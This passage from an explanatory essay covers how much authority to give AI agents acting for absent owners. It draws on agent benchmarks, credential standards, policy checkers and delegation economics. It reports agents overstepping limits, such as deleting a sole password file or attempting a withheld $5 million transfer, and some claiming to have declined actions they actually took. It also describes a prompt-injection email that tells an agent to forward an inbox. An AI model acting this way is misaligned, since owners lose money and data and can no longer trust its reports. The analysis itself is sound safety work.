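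This is an association, and asking the user may not have caused the difference. An agent might ask mainly when a limit is easy to notice, and it might have behaved well on those tasks anyway. The models that ask most are also not always the most restrained. GLM 5.3 consulted the user in 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, but GLM overstepped more often.

The timing of the questions suggests that asking earlier might help. Of the 1,315 runs in which the agent overstepped, it asked the user something before its first forbidden action in only 99. In another 214, it first contacted the user afterwards, when the user could only tell it to stop. But even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent always asked, agents would still overstep in about one run in seven, according to these figures.

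### Limits that nobody wrote down

A user can't refuse an action that the agent takes without proposing it first, so it matters whether the agent can work out a limit for itself. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in May 2026 on coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer, using scenarios generated by a program called OverEager-Gen.

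In one scenario, an agent has to tidy a folder containing two project files, two obvious junk files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the password file.

Qu and colleagues first ran a cautious, a moderate and a reckless script in each scenario to check that the scenario separated careful agents from careless ones. They kept a scenario only if each script triggered every trap that the more cautious scripts triggered, and the reckless script triggered at least one more than the cautious script. They also checked that an agent could complete the task without triggering any traps.

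Qu and colleagues then took 76 scenarios and wrote two versions of each request, identical except that only one stated what the user had consented to. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. Omitting the statement raised the overstepping rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

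Qu and colleagues interpret this as a problem with how people test agents. They argue that if the request spells out the limits, an agent can check its actions against the text and never has to infer a boundary. A benchmark that always states the limits will therefore make agents look better at judging scope than they are.

The conclusion about benchmarks seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that agents can't infer limits. People also follow rules better when they are told what the rules are, and GLM-4.6 still stayed within scope in about 83% of the scenarios with the statement removed. The comparison does show that good behavior under written limits is poor evidence of good behavior under unwritten ones. Implied authority depends on unwritten limits; for example, no one told the importer's agent not to order fish when the cold store was warm.

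The size of the effect is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they varied four other features at the same time, including the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the statement was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another. Owners should still write down the limits before they leave, since this takes little effort, but the benefit may be much smaller than in the first comparison.

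### The model and the software around it

OverEager-Gen also compared harnesses on a larger set of 500 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source alternative that more often stops to ask whether to continue. This suggests that a cautious owner could prevent most overstepping by changing the harness and keeping the model.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping team, makes this much less clear. It ran four harnesses with five models on 10,000 harmless requests and recorded overstepping in 19.51%. This time OpenHands was the worst harness, at 36% on average. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 42.8% of its runs in OpenHands and 19.6% in Claude Code.

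SNARE's scoring method may be part of the explanation. Besides checking for specific traps, it counts any net addition or deletion of files as overstepping, even one the user would have been happy with. For example, an agent that leaves a harmless notes file behind would fail.

SNARE also deliberately searches for scenarios that lead agents to overstep. It sorts its scenarios into 120 groups, by the type of overstepping and how the request expresses consent, and initially treats every group as equally likely to cause overstepping. It models each group's rate of overstepping with the probability distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), where *s* and *f* are the numbers of runs so far with and without overstepping. In each round it draws a random value from every group's distribution and favors the groups with the highest draws, so groups that have already caused overstepping tend to get more runs.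 Each of the 24 types of overstepping gets at least 15 of an agent's 500 runs, and the remaining 140 can go to the groups where the agent seems most likely to overstep. SNARE also adds one or two small pressures to each scenario. Qu and colleagues therefore call 19.51% an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method could bring out overstepping, and say that it does not estimate how often overstepping happens in normal use.

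SNARE's 19.51% and AuthorizationBench's 19.2% are close by coincidence. The two benchmarks use different tasks, models and definitions, and individual pairings in SNARE range from 4.8% to 57.2%.

SNARE attributes 56% of the variation it explains to the harness, 21% to the model, and the rest to how particular models and harnesses combine. In AuthorizationBench, the model matters more than the harness. Average rates range from 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models and from 18.1% to 19.7% across the three harnesses. AuthorizationBench gives every harness the same business tools, which may remove some of the differences that matter in coding. At present, one ranking is not enough to justify choosing a harness for its restraint. Testing the exact combination of model and harness on tasks like the ones it will have to do would be more informative.

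### Knowing when not to act

An agent with permission to act may still need to stop because the facts have changed or the instruction no longer makes sense. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records. An agent passes the pair only if it completes the first task and either declines the second or asks about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score more than 25%.

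The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the task pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of the ones they should have left alone. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required a report.

The most recent models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest, so the scores may well be out of date. The more lasting finding is that models that got better at tasks didn't always get better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have left alone than on the tasks it should have done.

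In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the problem and went ahead anyway. In the importer's case, the agent would read the failed sensor and then place the Friday fish order. The order of steps can also cause damage. Seven models that were asked to cancel and rebook a flight cancelled it before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have withheld, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

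The agent's report afterwards also matters, especially to an owner who will learn about everything from the messages. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. In 17.8% it held back but didn't clearly say so. Liu and colleagues count this second group as failures, which seems harsh in a test but reasonable in a cold store, where the stock will thaw if the agent drops the repair and tells nobody.

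### Long runs and absent users

AuthorizationBench stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not represent long assignments. In some tasks, a large amount of material obscures an earlier limit, but such short runs can't show what happens to a limit after several days of work and repeated compaction.

The risk of losing a rule could grow quickly over repeated compactions. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. Likewise, if each compaction has an independent 95% chance of preserving "€5,000 per order," the rule has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 compactions. The 95% is only an illustration, and software that restored the owner's limits to the text after every compaction would avoid most of this problem.

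An agent can also drift from its instructions without losing any text from its context. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Its customers gradually talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. No single conversation needed to override the agent's goal of making a profit. A five-minute test would probably have missed this, which is one reason a low score on a short benchmark shouldn't reassure someone who plans to be away for ten days.

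We can learn even less from the benchmarks about how agents behave when users can't be reached. In AuthorizationBench the user always gives a correct answer. In AgentAbstain an agent can pass by asking a question, and nothing gets worse while it waits for the reply. If the importer's agent asked about the €6,000 repair and heard nothing, it would have to decide what to do while the temperature in the store kept rising. It might keep to the limit or treat the silence as permission. Zhang and colleagues' 286 tasks could be a good way to test this, since a researcher would only have to stop the simulated user from replying and run them again.

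## Writing limits down in advance

An owner can settle some of this before leaving by writing a mandate, a grant of authority that states its purpose, permitted acts, limits and expiry in a form that software can check. A power of attorney is an older legal document with the same function, in which a principal names an agent and sets out what that agent may do, often because the principal expects to be abroad or ill.

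A general power of attorney covers nearly all of the principal's affairs, while a limited one covers a stated task, such as selling one house. An agent with a general power probably has authority to deal with unexpected events, but that breadth also lets a dishonest or foolish agent do far more damage. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006 that many US states have adopted, makes the general form somewhat safer. Even an agent with general authority can't make gifts, change who receives a life insurance payout or delegate its authority unless the document expressly allows it. The Act also lets the principal name a successor in case the first agent can't serve.

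The stated purpose of a grant of authority can limit it too. In *Danby v Coutts* (1885), the main clause of a power of attorney had no time limit, but the opening words said that the principal was going abroad and wanted attorneys to act during his absence. The English court held that their powers lasted only while he was away.

Suppose the frozen-food importer's owner writes this mandate before sailing:

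| Term | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the firm supplied so that it can fill customers' orders while I am at sea |
| Permitted acts | Order frozen food, pay for it, arrange delivery and write to suppliers about these orders |
| Amounts | At most €5,000 per order, including delivery, and €30,000 in total |
| Counterparties | The twelve suppliers and two freight firms on the attached list |
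| Condition | Pay only after the supplier has confirmed a delivery date |
| Forbidden acts | Borrowing money, deleting records, and adding or changing payees |
| Delegation | Another agent may book freight, up to €500 in total, and may not delegate further |
| Substitute | The firm's accountant may approve anything else up to €10,000 |
| Expiry | Noon on day ten, or earlier if I cancel it |

This is already better than "€5,000 per order." It specifies whether the limit includes delivery, and the total prevents the agent from placing fifty orders of €4,900. Whether €5,000 and €30,000 are the right figures and what happens if the owner dies while the mandate is in force are separate problems. The substitute may be the most valuable line in the mandate, because the accountant, if reachable, could approve the €6,000 repair to the cold store.

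Software can easily check an order's amount, payee or date against the mandate, but checking whether the order serves the mandate's purpose is much harder to program.

### Credentials that can only shrink

Most online services can already grant limited access through a standard called OAuth. The internet's main standards body published its current major version in 2012. When you connect an app to your calendar, the calendar's provider shows you the access the app is requesting and, if you agree, gives the app a token. The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels such as "read email" or "send email." The service checks these labels whenever the app makes a request.

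The service decides what scopes exist, and they are usually broad. Gmail has a scope for sending email but none for sending email only to twelve suppliers. The importer's agent needs the sending scope to order fish, and could also use it to accept the €25,000 offer for the stock. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an app request permission as specific as one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee, but only where the service supports it.

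An ordinary OAuth token also doesn't let its holder make a weaker copy for a helper. In 2014, researchers, mostly at Google, described a credential that does, called a macaroon. The service starts with a secret key *k* and computes a signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), where *id* identifies the credential. HMAC is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from its output. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "freight only," the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and gives the helper *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The helper can add another restriction in the same way, but can't remove "freight only" because that would require *s*₀. When the helper uses the credential, the service recomputes the chain from *k* and checks every restriction.

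Only a service that knows *k* can check a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check the credential. It expresses restrictions in a small logical language. In UCAN and ZCAP, each holder signs a statement naming the next holder, and the service follows the signatures back to the original grant. A thief who copies a UCAN or ZCAP credential can't use it without the holder's private key.

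Some of these designs are used far more widely than others. OAuth is used nearly everywhere, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI agents to tools, bases its authorization on OAuth. A few companies use macaroons or Biscuit in their products. UCAN and ZCAP come from community groups and are not official standards.

### Passing authority on

All four newer designs enforce attenuation, the rule that an agent can't give another agent more authority than it has itself. If *A*(*x*) is the set of acts that *x*'s grant allows, then *A*(helper) ⊆ *A*(agent) for any helper the agent delegates to.

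The law is stricter about helpers, since section 3.15 of the Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that blocking all delegation in software backfires, because an agent that can't give its helper a narrow credential tends to share its own. For example, the importer's agent might give a freight-booking service the full payment login so that the service can spend €300.

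That is a good argument for making narrow credentials possible, but it doesn't mean the agent should choose its own helpers. Bucci and colleagues also describe a "shadow delegate," which stays within the agent's limits even though the principal never agreed to involve it. Attenuation keeps the freight service from spending €5,000 but doesn't make it honest or competent, so the owner still has a reason to decide who may help.

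Attenuation also applies to each grant separately. Suppose the importer's agent may spend €5,000 and gives each of five helpers a credential for €5,000. No helper has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend €25,000 unless something keeps a running total. Dakota, whose software sets payment limits for agents, found a similar gap in lists of approved payees. When each payee has its own budget, adding a payee increases what the agent can spend even if nobody raises an existing budget. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling that covers all payees before anyone can add a new one.

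Separate grants can also combine into a power that nobody intended to give. For example, one mandate might let an agent add suppliers to the approved list so that it can find cheaper fish, and another might let it pay any approved supplier up to €5,000. Each seems reasonable alone, but an agent with both can pay anyone up to €5,000 by first adding them to the list. Firms have long guarded against this by having one employee approve suppliers and another pay them.

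A program that checks one act at a time would miss the problem because each step is permitted. The owner, or software working for the owner, has to consider what the grants allow in combination. That is why the importer's mandate forbids the agent from adding or changing payees.

### Rules for each tool call

An owner can also put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its use. One rule might allow a payment if the amount is at most €5,000 and the payee is on the approved list. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use a language model.

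Few users would write such rules for every task, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P′*, a program called a solver checks whether *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). If it is, the change takes effect immediately. If *P′* allows any call that *P* does not, the change is an expansion and needs approval, no matter how many other permissions it removes.

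In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent only find that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of their recent emails on Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that person. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model that drafts the policy, allowing the agent to send email would expand the policy again, which the user can refuse.

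Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks like this, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The main experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to run the agent and to write the policies.

The approval step did not contribute to these results, because every expansion in the main experiments was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The first draft of the policy, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection seems to come from starting with a narrow policy, which is encouraging for an owner who has to write the policy before leaving.

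The results for expansions are less encouraging. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which an owner at a desk could easily handle, but an owner at sea can't approve any of them. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, but in the example it would let the agent find Alice's list and then stop it from doing anything on the list.

AgentDojo and ASB test attacks by outsiders, whereas the agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often when they faced ordinary difficulties. Progent isn't designed to stop an agent from choosing badly among permitted options. If a developer's hidden instructions favored one of the importer's twelve suppliers, Progent would allow every order to that supplier.

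The policy may also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Language models make mistakes too, particularly when matching ordinary words to technical permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a model that read the names and descriptions of tools and labeled what each could do, such as spend, send or delete. Its labels exactly matched human annotators' labels for 69% of 100 tools it had not seen before. On a set of 120 that included those tools, the model scored 72.5%, while broad OAuth-style labels (read, write and admin) scored 16.7%.

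Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of act. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. A ban on deletion with that miss rate would be unreliable, so someone should probably check the list of tools by hand for the few acts an owner really fears.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea of a mandate to shopping. It covers requests where the user won't be there to approve the final price, such as "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100," an example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

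Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user reviews two "open" mandates, one limiting what the agent may buy and the other limiting how it may pay. The screen that displays them must run without a language model. Once the user agrees, both mandates are signed with either the user's key or that of the company providing the agent, and the user can leave. Each mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.

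AP2's *Flow Examples* describe the rest of the purchase. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment against the user's limits, and the merchant checks the goods against them. A code computed from the merchant's record links all the documents, so the agent can't get approval for one cart and pay for another.

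Much of the importer's mandate would translate directly. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows limits on payees, the size of each payment, total spending, how often the agent pays and the dates on which it pays. The limit on total spending works only if someone adds up the earlier payments. The standard limits don't cover the requirement that a supplier confirm a delivery date first, and there is no standard way to state a purpose. The same problem arises in one of AP2's own examples, where a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to encode, but the standard limit on goods uses product IDs, so the user would have to approve a list of acceptable seats unless someone defined a new kind of limit.

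AP2 is also designed for shorter absences than the importer's. If a merchant isn't sure that a cart fits the mandate, it can ask the user to come back and approve the cart. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour. The importer's mandates would have to last ten days, which would give a thief or a confused agent much longer to misuse them.

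Mandates are also vulnerable to reuse. Under AP2, a shopping agent is not supposed to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, because otherwise it could buy several different carts with one permission. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and mandates were meant to replace rules that the agent must enforce on itself. Payment companies would therefore need to track reuse themselves.

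The protocol is still at an early stage. Version 0.2 leaves delegation from one agent to another for later. It also specifies the limit on each payment in whole cents, but one example has a maximum of 100.50. Software that mixed up euros and cents would turn a €5,000 limit into €50 or €500,000.

Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The Alliance announced the donation on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the Alliance's payment specifications. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released its own draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies handling a card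 payment see what the consumer had authorized.

### An experiment with permission rules

Mandates also require commitment in advance, which people may be reluctant to make. In August 2026, Yan studied this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The user's requests required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

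Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In one group, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In another, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the 44 participants. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically," "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of act: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

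The people who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had help from the model. After adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, but the smaller one was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the required actions. Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

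The rules fell short mainly because of what participants put in them. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group, a participant had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaches they covered, but they also blocked 11 required actions. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose to be asked. Their choice was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day.

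People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaches they were asked about, against 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. The reason is less clear, but selection could explain part of the difference, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so faced fewer questions. It can't explain all of it, since 60.4% of all overreaches in the rules group went ahead.

Yan counts calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but implied authority would arguably often cover such an incidental step. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the call approved it. Without the call, the approval rates are 60.7% for the rules group and 32.4% and 39.8% for the other two, so the rules group's rate is still the highest.

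The experiment put no real money or data at stake, and its four categories were very coarse. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample. The experiment compared three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

Yan's participants were always there to answer, which is the most important feature for the importer. If they had been at sea and the software had treated every unanswered question as a refusal, the rules they wrote would have blocked about 94% of the overreach but let the assistant complete only half of the required actions. At least 31 of the 35 would have had no ride to the airport, because they wanted the assistant to ask before spending money. If the software had treated silence as consent instead, nearly all of the overreach would have gone ahead. Unless a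 substitute can answer, an absent owner who writes "ask me first" is in effect choosing "never" or "always," depending on a default they may not have noticed.

### Why no list is complete

The importer's mandate doesn't require the agent to ask first, but it still permits a bad order when the cold store fails. The usual Friday fish order is within both limits, a listed supplier has confirmed delivery and the mandate hasn't expired, so the order passes every check and the fish spoils. The agent's authority to place that order lapsed once it read the sensor, but the payment software checks the order only against the written terms.

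Now suppose a firm offers to deliver €900 of dry ice that night, which would keep the stock frozen until the accountant wakes up. Almost any owner would want the agent to buy it. But dry ice isn't frozen food and the firm isn't on the list, so the software blocks the payment.

The owner could fix both problems next time by adding a condition about the store's temperature and giving permission to buy what is needed to protect the stock. But then a supplier might recall a batch of prawns, or a strike might close the port. If 20 things could each go right or wrong during a voyage, there are more than a million combinations, and nobody will write instructions for all of them.

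In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare this problem to one economists have studied in contracts. They argue that people who specify an AI system's objectives will leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts: they can't foresee everything, describing what they can foresee takes a lot of work, and some of what matters is hard to verify.

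Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't cover it, the robot will knock it over. A human worker paid to move the same boxes would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't cover vases either. Law, custom and the worker's sense of what the employer would want fill the gap in the contract. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same outside sources, because longer specifications won't be enough.

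This argument also applies to a system like Progent, which always gives an answer because it blocks whatever the rules don't cover. That answer is useful only if it is the one the owner would have wanted, and in the dry ice case the owner would not have wanted a block.

Some limits don't need to be complete. An owner can forbid the agent to delete the firm's only copy of a record, or to pay a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday (a common sign of fraud), without predicting why the agent might try. Prohibitions like these work well when the act is nearly always harmful, software can recognize it, and waiting does little harm. The "never" rules in Yan's experiment were crude, but they held without anyone there to enforce them.

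Even a short list of prohibitions can fail if the agent finds another route to the same result. A rule against deleting emails wouldn't have stopped the agent that reset a whole server to delete one. Removing the agent's access to the server would have stopped it, and taking away a power, when the owner can, is usually safer than making a rule about its use. But an owner can't prevent the importer's two mistakes this way, because the fish and the dry ice are ordinary purchases that no sensible owner would ban outright. Choosing correctly between them depends on how much discretion the agent has.

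## How much discretion to grant

An agent with more discretion can make better use of what it learns after the owner has left, such as the reading from a failed cold store, but it can also act more on its own inclinations. Economists call this trade-off the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in the 1970s. In it, the principal can't pay the agent to behave better and can only choose which decisions to allow.

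In the simplest version, the right decision is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees θ. If the agent chooses *a*, the principal loses (*a* − θ)², so one big mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. The agent would rather choose θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias.

Suppose the right size for the importer's next order could be anything from €0 to €10,000, and the agent tends to order €2,000 too much, perhaps because its developer earns a commission. On a scale where €10,000 is 1, the bias is 0.2. The model fits any agent that errs in the same direction each time, even if the agent doesn't want anything.

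### Why a ceiling works

With full discretion, every order is too large by *b*, so the loss is *b*². With none, the owner fixes every order at the midpoint, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12. With a ceiling *c*, the agent orders θ + *b* until that reaches *c*, and orders *c* from then on. The expected loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first term covers the orders below the ceiling, and the second comes from integrating (*c* − θ)² over the rest. The derivative is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. Substituting this into the formula gives a loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, which is always less than *b*². The result holds for biases up to 1/2, where the ceiling is at the midpoint and the agent has no discretion.

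| Rule when *b* = 0.2 | Expected loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.040 | €2,000 |
| Ceiling of €8,000 | 0.029 | about €1,710 |
| Every order fixed at €5,000 | 0.083 | about €2,890 |

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a condition that explains why the ceiling belongs at €8,000. The ceiling should equal the order an owner would choose knowing only that the agent had hit it. An agent that hits an €8,000 ceiling would like to order at least that much, so the right order is at least €6,000. Over the range from €6,000 to €10,000, the right order averages €8,000, so the owner would choose €8,000 too.

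A more elaborate list of permitted orders wouldn't help. Suppose the owner also bans orders between €3,000 and €5,000. An agent that would have ordered €3,800 now orders €3,000, and one that would have ordered €4,200 orders €5,000. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that a gap like this leaves the average error unchanged but spreads the errors out, and a squared loss penalizes spread. For the affected orders, the expected loss rises from 0.040 to about 0.043.

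Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the model in 1991 to biases that vary with circumstances. They found that a single permitted range is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to circumstances, when the principal should offer just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions for a single range to be best, and shows that they hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough.

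### When the owner doesn't know the bias

The €8,000 ceiling assumes a bias of €2,000, which few owners could measure. Tanner finds that a single ceiling for every possible agent is still best when losses are squared, and that it should be lower when larger biases are more likely. In the simple model, the best ceiling is 1 − √E[*b*²], provided no possible bias exceeds that ceiling. If the bias is equally likely to be €1,000 or €3,000, the best ceiling is about €7,760, slightly below the €8,000 for the average bias.

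Underestimating the agent's bias does more harm than overestimating it. If the owner sets the ceiling at €8,000 and the bias is €4,000, the expected loss is 0.088, which is worse than fixing every order at €5,000. If the agent has no bias, the expected loss under the same ceiling is only 0.003. An owner who is unsure of the bias should therefore err toward a lower ceiling.

The bias can also change while the owner is away. A developer might replace the underlying model on day six, leaving a ceiling that was set for the old model. If the new model tends to order too little, the ceiling won't help, and the owner needs a minimum order instead.

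Some agents would choose the same thing whatever they learned. An agent that always spends as much as it can will order €8,000 every week under an €8,000 ceiling, and the owner will learn nothing from its orders about what the firm needs. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies agents like this and finds that the principal does better by accepting or rejecting each proposal. Someone must be available to review the proposals, such as the importer's accountant.

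The owner may not know how likely different circumstances are, either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. Among fixed rules, it finds that full discretion is best for biases up to 1/2 and no discretion is best above that. The ceiling at 1 − *b* has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, *b*², and a smaller average loss if all values of θ are equally likely.

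He and colleagues show that drawing the limits at random can improve on both. Their best rule always allows one modest default order, always bans the orders just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range. The ban stops the agent from nudging the default upward, so the agent departs from it only when the case for a much larger order is strong. With a bias of €5,000, this cuts the worst-case loss from 0.250 to 0.166. With a bias of €2,000, it cuts the loss only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which hardly justifies the added complexity. If the owner knows only the largest possible bias, He and colleagues recommend designing the rule for that.

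McGovern, Napp and Zheng's *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) shows that, under some symmetry conditions, a principal who knows nothing about how circumstances are distributed can't improve the worst case by linking several decisions, as a total budget does. This is only a weak argument against the €30,000 total in the importer's mandate, because the model takes the number of decisions as given, and the total is there to keep that number down.

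The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows θ. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn it. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule bans the decision it would make without learning θ, because an agent that can fall back on that decision has little reason to investigate. Their principal can't observe the agent's effort, but the importer's owner can require the agent to read the sensor before each order and have software check that it did.

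All of these models assume that the agent stays inside the permitted range, but the agents in AuthorizationBench often didn't. A ceiling therefore works as the theory predicts only where something like the payment software enforces it.

### Acting or waiting

The agent's main decision in the cold store is whether to act at all, rather than how much to order. The earlier comparison of repair and sale assumed that the alarm was true, but sensors can fail. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is true. If it is, suppose that doing nothing carries an 80% chance of losing the €40,000 of stock, an expected loss of €32,000. A repair costs €6,000 and, if the alarm is true, leaves an expected loss of €3,200 because it may fail or come too late. Selling the stock for €25,000 loses €15,000 whether or not the alarm is true.

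Repair beats waiting when 6,000 + 3,200*q* < 32,000*q*, or when *q* is above about 21%. Sale beats waiting when 15,000 < 32,000*q*, or when *q* is above about 47%. The sale never beats the repair, which costs an expected €9,200 even if the alarm is certainly true, so it matters only if the repair is impossible. (Whether the law would permit either is a question about emergency authority.)

An alarm that seems convincing may still fall below these thresholds. If the store fails on one day in 500, and the sensor never misses a failure but gives a false alarm on one day in 200, only about 29% of alarms are true. That is enough to justify the repair but not the sale. If a separate thermometer, which wrongly shows a failure 5% of the time, also shows a failure, the probability rises to about 89%. The agent should therefore read the thermometer before it does anything expensive.

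### Acts that keep the choice open

Unlike repair or sale, buying the €900 of dry ice postpones the decision until morning. Suppose the ice keeps the stock safe overnight, and by morning someone has established whether the store is broken and can order the repair if it is. The expected cost is then 900 + 9,200*q*.

| Probability that the alarm is true | Wait | Repair now | Sell now | Dry ice, then decide |
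|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3,200 | €6,320 | €15,000 | €1,820 |
| 30% | €9,600 | €6,960 | €15,000 | €3,660 |
| 50% | €16,000 | €7,600 | €15,000 | €5,500 |
| 90% | €28,800 | €8,880 | €15,000 | €9,180 |

Dry ice is the cheapest choice whenever *q* is between about 4% and 85%, so an agent with only a vague idea of *q* can be fairly confident about buying it, but not about choosing the repair or the sale. Above 85%, the firm will almost certainly need the repair anyway, and the dry ice is mostly wasted money.

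Strictly speaking, the firm can't reverse the purchase, because the €900 is gone, but the mistake is small and leaves every later option open. A sale removes options, because the buyer's lorry has left with the stock. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an early irreversible step by an AI agent also limits how anyone can correct the later ones, so it can do much more harm than is apparent at the time.

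An agent in doubt should sometimes act, because waiting can also be irreversible. Thawed fish, for example, can't be refrozen and sold as new. Agents can also be wrong about what they can undo, as the gym agent was when it cancelled a stranger's booking.

### What asking is worth

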